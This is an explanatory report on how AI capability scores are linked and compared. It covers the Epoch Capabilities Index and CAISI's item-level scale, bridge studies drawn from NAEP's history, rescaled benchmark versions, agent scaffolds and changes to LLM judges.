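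These simulations favored the formula because Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter formula that he then fitted. Each product therefore had a single ability, and there was no model-by-pool interaction. He also required every product to face at least two types of attack and every type to have results from at least three products. In the cybersecurity case, each combination had 500 trials, whereas AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions with one answer per model. The results are a good reason to adjust for difficulty when the table has gaps, but they do not show that the adjustment works between benchmarks that measure different abilities.

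### Old models as a bridge to new ones

To connect an old benchmark to a new one, a model has to solve some but not all of the tasks on each. A frontier model may solve every task on the old benchmark, and an old model may solve none on the new one. A model with a 2% chance of solving each task on a 66-task benchmark has about a 26% chance of solving none, and a score of zero sets only an upper limit on its ability. The useful shared models are therefore those of intermediate strength, and there may be few of them.

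Different questions may also be hard for newer models. To test this, ATLAS estimated ARC's question difficulties from 2,998 models released before May 2024 and applied them to 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, 50% higher than the 0.084 for a random split. The estimates are still usable, but all these models came from a leaderboard of open models, and today's frontier models are more than two years newer than those used to estimate the difficulties.

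Operators can reduce the problem by running each new frontier model on both the old and new benchmarks while the model is still available. Even if these models score close to the maximum on the old benchmark, results from a few of them would show whether the link between the two benchmarks that holds for weaker models still holds near the top.

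## Single indexes built from incomplete score tables

Two organizations give each model one capability score by linking dozens of benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, fits its own scale when it evaluates new models. Epoch starts from each model's total score on a benchmark, while CAISI starts from results on individual tasks.

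### Epoch's original method

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch's index. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five authors work there. The formula is the two-parameter one, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability can then take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

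The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 possible combinations, or about seven scores per model. From these scores they estimated 253 numbers: a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, minus two values set by convention. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. When a model had results from several settings on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest, which favors models tested in many settings.

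A model with only one score can't link benchmarks, and one odd result can distort the link from a model with only two or three. The researchers therefore dropped every model with three or fewer scores. When they relaxed this rule, more models had surprisingly high or low capability estimates, but the overall results were similar.

The fit minimizes

Σ(observed score − predicted score)² + λ(ΣC² + ΣD² + Σα²).

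The second term is a penalty on large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which documents the older fitting method, gives the penalty's weight, λ, as 0.1 divided by the number of free parameters, or 0.1/253 for this table. With that weight, a capability of 2.65, the paper's estimate for GPT-5, adds the same penalty as an error of about five percentage points on one score. The penalty therefore has little effect on the estimate for a model with many informative scores.

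The researchers fixed the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60. Using a different benchmark as the reference changed the estimates only slightly.

The paper's error bars show how far one model's capability can move before the total error of the fit rises by 5%. That threshold doesn't correspond to any stated probability, so the bars are not confidence intervals. Because the total covers every model, adding results for other models would widen a model's bar even if its own results stayed the same. If the prediction errors were independent and equally large, a 95% interval would end where the total error had risen by about 0.3%, which would make it roughly a quarter as wide as the paper's bars.

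Every benchmark score counts equally in the fit, whether it summarizes the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU or a few dozen contest problems. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new answers. Splitting a coding benchmark, for example, would raise the overall scores of models that are good at coding. The researchers accepted equal weighting because many benchmarks publish only total scores, and using totals let them include a wider range of tests.

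The estimated pace of progress is less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year in the main fit. In 100 refits on random subsets of the benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

### The index since November 2026

Epoch has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same curve but assumes that scores scatter less around it near 0% and 100%. The standard deviation of a score is

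2s√(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 0.1, the typical error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Each published index score is now the average of a range of plausible values and comes with a 90% interval.

The rule for including models is also stricter. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after normalization, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its capability. A frontier model that solves nearly everything on older benchmarks therefore needs results on at least four harder ones.

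The new noise formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. In this kind of fit, an observed score y affects the estimate through its log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). The log-odds are 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%, so the credit for a perfect score depends on where Epoch caps it. Two weeks after the change, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cap affects the index.

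Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither score has a margin of error. The interval for any other model is for its position relative to these two. An error in the estimated gap between them would stretch or shrink the whole scale. A 5% error would put a model at 174 off by about 2 points.

GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index in September with a score of 166, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch changed its method between these dates, and it also refits all the data together when new results arrive, which can shift old scores. A reader measuring Fable's lead over Astra should therefore take both scores from the same version of the index.

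The index also has separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that domain. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 for the cybersecurity version and fits it separately.

The domain versions show whether a model is better in one domain than its general score predicts. In September, Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, so its math results resembled those of a model with a general score of 170. But they can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software. Each version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the gap between the two models is 20 points in every domain, however much their skills differ.

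### CAISI's item-level model

CAISI (2026) used a simpler formula on more detailed data to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It treated each task as an item and set all slopes to 1, which gives the one-parameter item response formula. CAISI chose this formula because it is simple and predicts results well. The May fit covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

With equal slopes, a model's estimated ability depends only on which tasks it attempted and the weighted number it solved. Two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same weighted number get the same estimate, even if one solves more of the hard tasks and fewer of the easy ones.

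CAISI gives its five domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Splitting a mathematics benchmark in two would therefore change the balance among the mathematics benchmarks but would not give mathematics more weight overall. Equal weighting is still a choice, and it affects how much each benchmark counts. CAISI's results table lists nine benchmarks, including one for abstract reasoning and three for mathematics. If the fit used only those nine, the reasoning benchmark would count as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

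The fit also includes older benchmarks that are no longer in the results table. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) names six of them, including the hacking test Cybench and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. These tests provide a basis for comparing new models with old ones, which may fail nearly all of today's hacking challenges.

The July fit used 15 benchmarks, none of which tested abstract reasoning. CAISI's "overall capabilities" therefore covered five domains in May but only four in July. A model's score could change between the two fits even if its results on the remaining benchmarks stayed the same.

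CAISI also keeps test conditions the same, which Epoch cannot do for scores from outside sources. It runs agent tasks in one standard scaffold and limits each model to 1 million weighted tokens (pieces of text) on two of the benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The weighting counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and all input tokens at 2%. The results therefore describe each model in that scaffold, which may suit some models better than others. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and budget.

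### Fourteen times the odds

In May, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The scale has the same unit as Elo, so the 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro (10^(460/400)). If the two errors are independent, that ratio ranges from about 11 to 18.

The formula applies this ratio to every task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's should be 61%.

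The percentages that CAISI published for each benchmark give much smaller ratios.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
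| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | no finite value |

The typical ratio (a geometric mean) is about 3 if we leave out OTIS-AIME and weight the domains equally. The hacking test entry needs some care because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of the tasks, using the fitted formula itself. PortBench gives partial credit, so its ratio doesn't strictly describe the odds of solving a task.

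Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can explain much of the gap between 3 and 14. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard, and DeepSeek solves 90% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones, or 46% overall. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving each task, it would solve 99% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, or 61% overall. The odds ratio between 61% and 46% is only 1.8, because GPT-5.5 has little room to improve on the easy tasks and still fails most of the hard ones.

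This explanation works for the hacking test if its tasks vary in difficulty by an ordinary amount. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2 logits, a ratio of 14 on each task becomes about 5 for the whole test. For SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation would have to be about 11 logits, which is hard to believe. But a test with many very easy tasks and some impossible ones could produce the same small ratio, and Ho and colleagues note that errors in some benchmarks prevent any model from reaching 100%. So we can't tell from the total scores alone whether the formula is wrong for SWE-bench Verified.

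Averaging can't explain a reversed order, however. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task, so its expected score should be higher on every benchmark, however the difficulties are spread. Yet DeepSeek scored higher on four of the nine (FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests), by 1 to 5 percentage points. Chance could explain some of these leads. But Opus leads by 14 to 17 points on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so the two models probably have different strengths that a single ability score can't describe.

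The 14-to-1 figure is therefore a prediction from the formula and not something CAISI measured on any benchmark. It is probably too high for contest mathematics, where the two models had similar scores.

### The objection that capability is not one number

Both indexes assume that a single number can describe a model's capability. If that were true, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order apart from noise, because neither formula lets a more capable model have a lower expected score. Critics can argue that the order changes between benchmarks in ways that follow consistent patterns of skill, so a model's index score depends on which of its skills people happened to test.

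Models with equal index scores can perform very differently on the same benchmark. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI rated both Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and Falcon-40B at about 104, but they scored 66% and 25% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems. O3-mini on its medium setting and one version of Claude Opus 4.1 were both rated 138.6, but they scored 64% and 40% on OTIS Mock AIME, a harder math test.

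Differences like these don't seem to be isolated cases. Epoch AI also compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same domain and 0.68 between two in different domains. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, dividing 0.68 by 0.79 suggests that abilities in different domains have a correlation of about 0.86. That is high, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation in one domain's ability unexplained by another's.

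These correlations are also likely to overstate the agreement among current frontier models because, as Epoch warns, results spread over many years raise them. A correlation of 0.86 would fall to about 0.39 among models whose abilities vary a quarter as much, by the same calculation as for the SAT and ACT. The individual correlations may also be imprecise, since Epoch included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. Two unrelated benchmarks with five shared models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

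The clearest patterns in the index's prediction errors involve developers. Ho and colleagues found that the index underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two developers focus on different skills.

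Greg Burnham, writing for Epoch in 2025, had looked for such patterns in nearly the same data with principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of scores that vary most across models. The first component was close to the general index. He called the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. The two components together explained most of the variation in scores.

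Later models show part of the same pattern. According to the Epoch AI staff page *Alexander Barry*, which lists the group's findings, Claude models in May 2026 still did better on software than their general scores predicted, as they had in most generations. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. CAISI's July report also found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 overall, but about as well as the newer Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

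Adding people to the scale makes the problem much worse. Epoch AI notes that the index measures how hard a benchmark is for AI models, not for people. No single difficulty scale can fit both groups, because most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern.

An extended version of the index therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and performance on older question-answering tests. The test-takers include humans at several skill levels, from average people to committees of experts. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version. Frontier models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge but below the experts in abstract reasoning.

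The exercise is good evidence that one number is not enough when people are included, but weak evidence for these four abilities in particular. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the fit produced a single set of abilities only with added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with those assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

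### The case for a single number

Defenders of the index can reply that one number predicts most scores well. The formula fitted by Ho and colleagues accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. It accounted for less of the variation within individual benchmarks, averaging 71% for those with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

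The index can also predict results not used to build it, such as METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes at a given success rate. The researchers estimated the relationship between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon from about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test.

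They also checked whether developers had raised their models' scores by focusing on particular benchmarks. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher when fitted only to benchmarks that leading developers report than when fitted to other benchmarks. That difference is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar differences.

As with the correlations, much of this success comes from the wide range of models. Choosing between two leading models is harder. A ten-point error in a score near 50% corresponds to about 2 index points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces random errors but doesn't remove the effect of a model's particular strengths. Astra's 2-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September was small enough to depend on the mix of benchmarks.

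Estimating more abilities per model would describe the models better but require more data. With about seven scores per model, four abilities would leave fewer than two scores for each. A single number is sensible for a sparse table if readers treat it as an average over a particular set of tests. Ho and colleagues say their set is probably tilted toward mathematics and reasoning.

The intervals in the Bayesian version show how precisely the data locate a model on a single scale, but they don't include uncertainty about whether a single scale exists. They are probably also too narrow, because related models, such as those in the Claude family, share strengths.

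### Links that depend on the models behind them

A model's strengths in particular skills also affect the links between benchmarks. Suppose a new mathematics benchmark and a new software benchmark have only one model in common, GPT-6 Astra, which scores 50% on both. The formula gives Astra a single capability score, so it treats the two benchmarks as equally difficult. But Astra's results look like those of a model with a score of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. For models with more balanced skills, the mathematics benchmark is about 6 points harder.

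Now suppose that balanced model Y scores 50% on the mathematics benchmark, balanced model Z scores 50% on the software benchmark, and neither takes the other test. The index rates them equal, although Y should be 6 points ahead. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the error equals about five months of progress.

A different shared model could reverse the error. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software and 164 overall in September, so its results outside software must be weaker on the whole. If it were the only model linking the two new benchmarks, the index would probably treat the software benchmark as easier than it is and so underrate Z.

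Some of these errors cancel when the benchmarks share more models, unless most of those models come from one family. For example, if Claude models provided most of the overlap between SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, GeoBench would look too hard. A Gemini model with results only on image tests would then benefit from both its strength with images and the inflated difficulty. Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random, which doesn't test for this directly. A better check would be to leave out one developer's models at a time and see whether the estimated difficulties change.

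Missing scores can distort the ranking even when all the benchmark difficulties are correct. With only its software scores, Fable 5.1 would have had an index score of about 167 and ranked above Astra, which scored 166. It ranked below Astra when all its results were included. The rule requiring four scores doesn't prevent this, because all four could come from the same domain.

### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

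Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ. It argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree is the same amount of additional heat.

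In the formula, every 10-point gain on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^(10α), where α is the benchmark's slope. With the slopes in Epoch AI's documentation, the factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

However, another definition of an equal step fits the data about as well. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which accounted for 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 86% for the S-shaped curve. Under the curve, moving from 50% to 73% is the same size of step as moving from 73% to 88%, because each multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Under the straight line, the first step is about 1.5 times as large as the second.

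The choice of scale affects claims about the pace of progress. The same paper found that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A scale that stretched the upper range would make this acceleration look larger, and one that compressed it could make the acceleration disappear. The detection method also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

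Equal steps also don't necessarily match what users notice. When the researchers included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1, yet the first had impressed many people more. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second gain less noticeable, and they warn that estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

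Equal steps on the index may also differ in value, depending on what people want from a model. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 10-point gain meant roughly a fourfold increase, such as from 5 minutes to 20 minutes or from 5 hours to 20 hours. The first increase might only save someone a few short tasks, while the second might let a company hand whole projects over to the model.

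## New benchmark versions, agent software and automated graders

The links described so far assume that a test works the same way every time. The best-known failure of that assumption came in 1986, when the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal survey of student achievement, recorded steep falls in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds. NAEP's officials did not believe the result. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds' reading scores and the scores in other subjects looked normal, and that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar fall. NAEP's director argued that everyone would have noticed a real drop of that size.

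The test had changed in several ways since 1984. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reported the findings of a panel appointed by the US Education Department. Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, and most of the panel thought the changes to the test might have hurt the weaker readers. Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and that a shift away from phonics might have harmed weak 9-year-old readers. The panel's chairman replied that curricula don't change that fast.

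Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling and scaling but could not estimate the effect of the changed procedures. They had 1984 results from the old procedures and 1986 results from the new ones, so they could not tell whether the fall in scores came from a harder test or weaker readers.

### How a bridge study separates the two

In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of students, a design that statisticians call a bridge study. It works because the apparent change between two years is the sum of two parts:

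new₂ − old₁ = (new₂ − old₂) + (old₂ − old₁).

Here old₁ is the average score on the old version in the first year, and old₂ and new₂ are the averages on the two versions in the second year. The difference new₂ − old₂ is the effect of changing the test, and old₂ − old₁ is the change in the students. Measuring old₂ requires a bridge, in which a random part of the second year's students take the old version.

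NAEP ran its bridge study two years late, so its analysts had to assume that the changes had the same effect in 1988 as in 1986. Suppose students averaged 300 on the old version in 1984 and 288 on the new one in 1986. In 1988, random halves of a sample average 299 on the old version and 291 on the new one, so the new version lowers scores by 8 points. Adding 8 points to the 1986 average corrects it to 296, which means the students' reading fell by 4 points from 1984 to 1986 instead of 12.

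Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. They thought most of the drop originally reported probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, and they advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that the researchers still did not fully understand the results and that NAEP again withheld the 1986 scores.

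NAEP took the advice seriously and now groups questions into blocks that always appear together. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that a question's estimated difficulty may hold only in the booklet where students saw it. For the same reason, NAEP prefers to link versions through random samples of one population rather than through shared questions. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* says that NAEP also split into two programs after 1986. The main assessment follows changes in the curriculum, while the long-term trend assessment keeps the old questions and procedures. When the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) redesigned the trend assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new designs side by side.

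However, questions on a frozen test can still change in difficulty. Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain that became easier over several assessments, presumably because the news covered the subject more. The two programs also measured different rates of progress. Beaton and Chromy (2010) converted both to one scale in *NAEP Trends* and found that mathematics scores since 1990 had risen by 1.48 points a year among fourth-graders on the main assessment but by 0.78 among 9-year-olds on the trend assessment. The programs differ in content, question format and sampling, any of which could contribute to the gap.

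Bridge studies are easier with AI models than with students. A model with fixed weights doesn't change between tests, so old₂ − old₁ is zero apart from noise. Any larger change in its score must come from the test, the software around the model or the grader. An operator can therefore measure the effect of a new version by running a few old models on it. It is harder to tell whether the effect is the same for much stronger models.

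### When a new version stretches the scale

Fabricio Costa examined two such changes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of public evidence up to August 2026. One is the move from version 1.0 to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which measure task length. Seven systems have results on both versions, and Costa fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon).

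If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, and leaving out any one system gave estimates between 1.126 and 1.275. At 1.206, a doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one.

The slope β matters most for models far beyond the shared ones. Suppose a typical shared system has a horizon of one hour on both versions, and a stronger model has a horizon of 8 hours, or three doublings more, on the old version. The stronger model's converted horizon is 2^(3β) hours, which is 12 hours at the estimated slope but ranges from about 8 to 18 hours across the interval. Uncertainty in α would widen this range further.

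The change of scale also affects the apparent speed of progress. If horizons doubled every six months on the old version, the same models' horizons would double about every five months on the new one. Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in Costa's record, so a change in METR's scale affects much of the public evidence.

Costa used ordinary regression, which treats the old horizons as exact and gives a different line if the two versions are swapped. This asymmetry makes little difference here because the published interval implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the versions. Matching their spreads instead would give a slope of about 1.22.

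The other change is from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, and six systems have scores on both. The estimated slope is close to 1 on a log-odds scale and close to 2 on a logarithmic scale. The table shows what each slope implies for higher scores, assuming that a model with 80% on MMLU scores 55% on MMLU-Pro.

| Scale for the link | Slope | 90% on MMLU converts to | 95% on MMLU converts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.98 | 73% | 85% |
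| Bell curve (probit) | 1.04 | 72% | 83% |
| Percentages | 1.31 | 68% | 75% |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 | 69% | 77% |

The conversions differ by 5 percentage points for a model at 90% and by 10 for a model at 95%. Six systems are too few to determine which scale is right. Log-odds and the bell curve both keep converted scores between 0% and 100%, which is a reason to prefer them but doesn't prove that either is correct. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so even a well-estimated line would not make the two tests interchangeable.

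The slope of 0.98 is also weak evidence that the versions differ only by a shift in log-odds, since its interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. If the true slope were 0.98, a study of this size would have about a 6% chance of detecting the difference from 1, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. For the METR link, the chance of detecting a difference from 1 was 63%, assuming the true slope equaled the observed one.

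Detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 takes 23 to 31 shared systems, but it could take far fewer if their scores were more spread out. With twice the spread, the METR link would need about 10 systems instead of 31. An operator who can rerun only a few models should therefore choose them from across the range of scores instead of several similar ones.

An index's scores are also hard to compare across versions when its operator replaces whole tests, as Artificial Analysis did in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. The top score fell by 23 points, but adding 23 points to every new score would not restore the old scale. Suppose an index averages four tests. Model A scores 95% on two of them and 55% on the other two, for an average of 75%. Model B scores 85% on the first two and 63% on the others, for an average of 74%. If the operator swaps the first two tests for harder ones on which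 both models score 30%, A drops to 42.5% and B to 46.5%, so their order reverses although neither model has changed. Comparing an old model with a new one on such an index requires running the old model on the new tests.

### Ranking models and ranking agents

On agent benchmarks, the scaffold can change while the tasks stay the same. Hardy and colleagues estimated how much changing the scaffold affects rankings on 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index, another collection of agent tests. Their data contain 30,859 runs, each of one model in one scaffold on one task.

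They divided the variation in the log-odds of success into several parts. Some of it, σ²M, comes from lasting differences between models. Other parts come from advantages that a model has only on particular tasks (σ²IM) or only in particular scaffolds (σ²MA), and σ²e is what remains. With t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

σ²M / (σ²M + σ²IM/t + σ²MA/s + σ²e/(ts)).

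The formula includes a scaffold's effect only when the scaffold helps some models more than others, because helping all models equally leaves their order unchanged. Only testing more scaffolds reduces the influence of this uneven effect.

Suppose σ²M, σ²IM and σ²MA are all 1 and σ²e is 3.3. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 0.48. Doubling the number of tasks raises it to 0.49, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.50. Running the original 50 tasks in a second scaffold takes the same number of runs as doubling the tasks but raises the reliability to 0.64.

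A company buying a finished agent instead wants the best combination of model and scaffold, so an advantage that exists only in one scaffold still counts. If the scaffolds' own overall effects and their own effects on particular tasks also each have a variance of 1, ranking the combinations on the same 50 tasks has a reliability of 0.97.

The nine real benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard show a similar contrast. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Reliability is the square of the correlation between measured and true standing, so for models alone that correlation is between 0.38 and 0.92. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation test that already has 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

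Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they estimated 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. This measure works like a correlation, so it also indicates how well shared models could link two pools that use different scaffolds. The residual spread around the link would be about 0.54 standard deviations for CORE-Bench Hard and 1.30 for Online-Mind2Web, so the Online-Mind2Web link would need almost six times as many shared models for the same precision. Even then, its converted scores would predict a model's result less accurately than guessing the average score for every model, because the correlation is below 0.5.

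These estimates are imprecise because each of the nine benchmarks has results from only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58. The evidence that scaffolds matter is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much they matter on any one benchmark.

Testing on more benchmarks also helps to rank models across many kinds of agent task. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, whereas running about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. The pooled estimates had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for plain averages, but each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models.

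The wording of the instructions can affect scores, as can the scaffold. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without the developer's prompt, a drop that would lower a score of 96% to between 86% and 91%. On the three mathematics contests in CAISI's May results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were never more than 3 percentage points apart, so a difference in prompts could easily have changed which one scored higher.

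### When the grader changes

Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge to grade answers that a simple program can't check, and operators may replace the judge when a newer version comes out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the effects of such a replacement. Old and new versions of three open-weight judges scored the same 348 research proposals, derived from machine-learning conference submissions, under the same instructions. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, including some with known flaws and some without.

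The table shows each judge's average shift in standard deviations, how much of the top 30% of proposals changed, and how much more it changed than between two runs of the same version.

| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Top 30% that changed | Excess over repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
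| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Newer judges were not consistently stricter, contrary to a common assumption. A judge's scores vary from run to run, so the turnover figures need to be read alongside the last column. About two-thirds of Qwen's turnover would have happened without a change of version, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the change.

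The new Mistral judge had the worst failure, which the averages don't show. It gave 93% of the proposals outside the anchors the same score, so it could hardly rank them. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. The fault was in turning the assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same judge distinguished good work from bad normally on a separate set of code reviews.

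### What recalibration can repair

If the new judge is more lenient than the old one by a constant amount, an operator can convert old scores to the new scale by having both versions grade a set of anchors. This doesn't work if the new judge weighs the criteria differently. Suppose one proposal scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another scores 5 and 7. A judge that weighs the two criteria equally gives both proposals a 6. A new judge that counts soundness twice as much as novelty gives them 6.7 and 5.7, so no conversion of the old 6 can produce the right new score for both.

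Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors for the Qwen and Gemma judges and required it to explain at least two-thirds of the average shift on the other proposals, but it failed for both. The choice of anchors partly caused the failure for Gemma, because the old judge's scores for them covered only two points and so gave little information about the slope. Lines fitted to random samples of ordinary proposals did better for Qwen, typically explaining 76 to 81% of the average shift when the sample had 40 or more proposals. For Gemma, they still missed the requirement in 77% of samples of 80.

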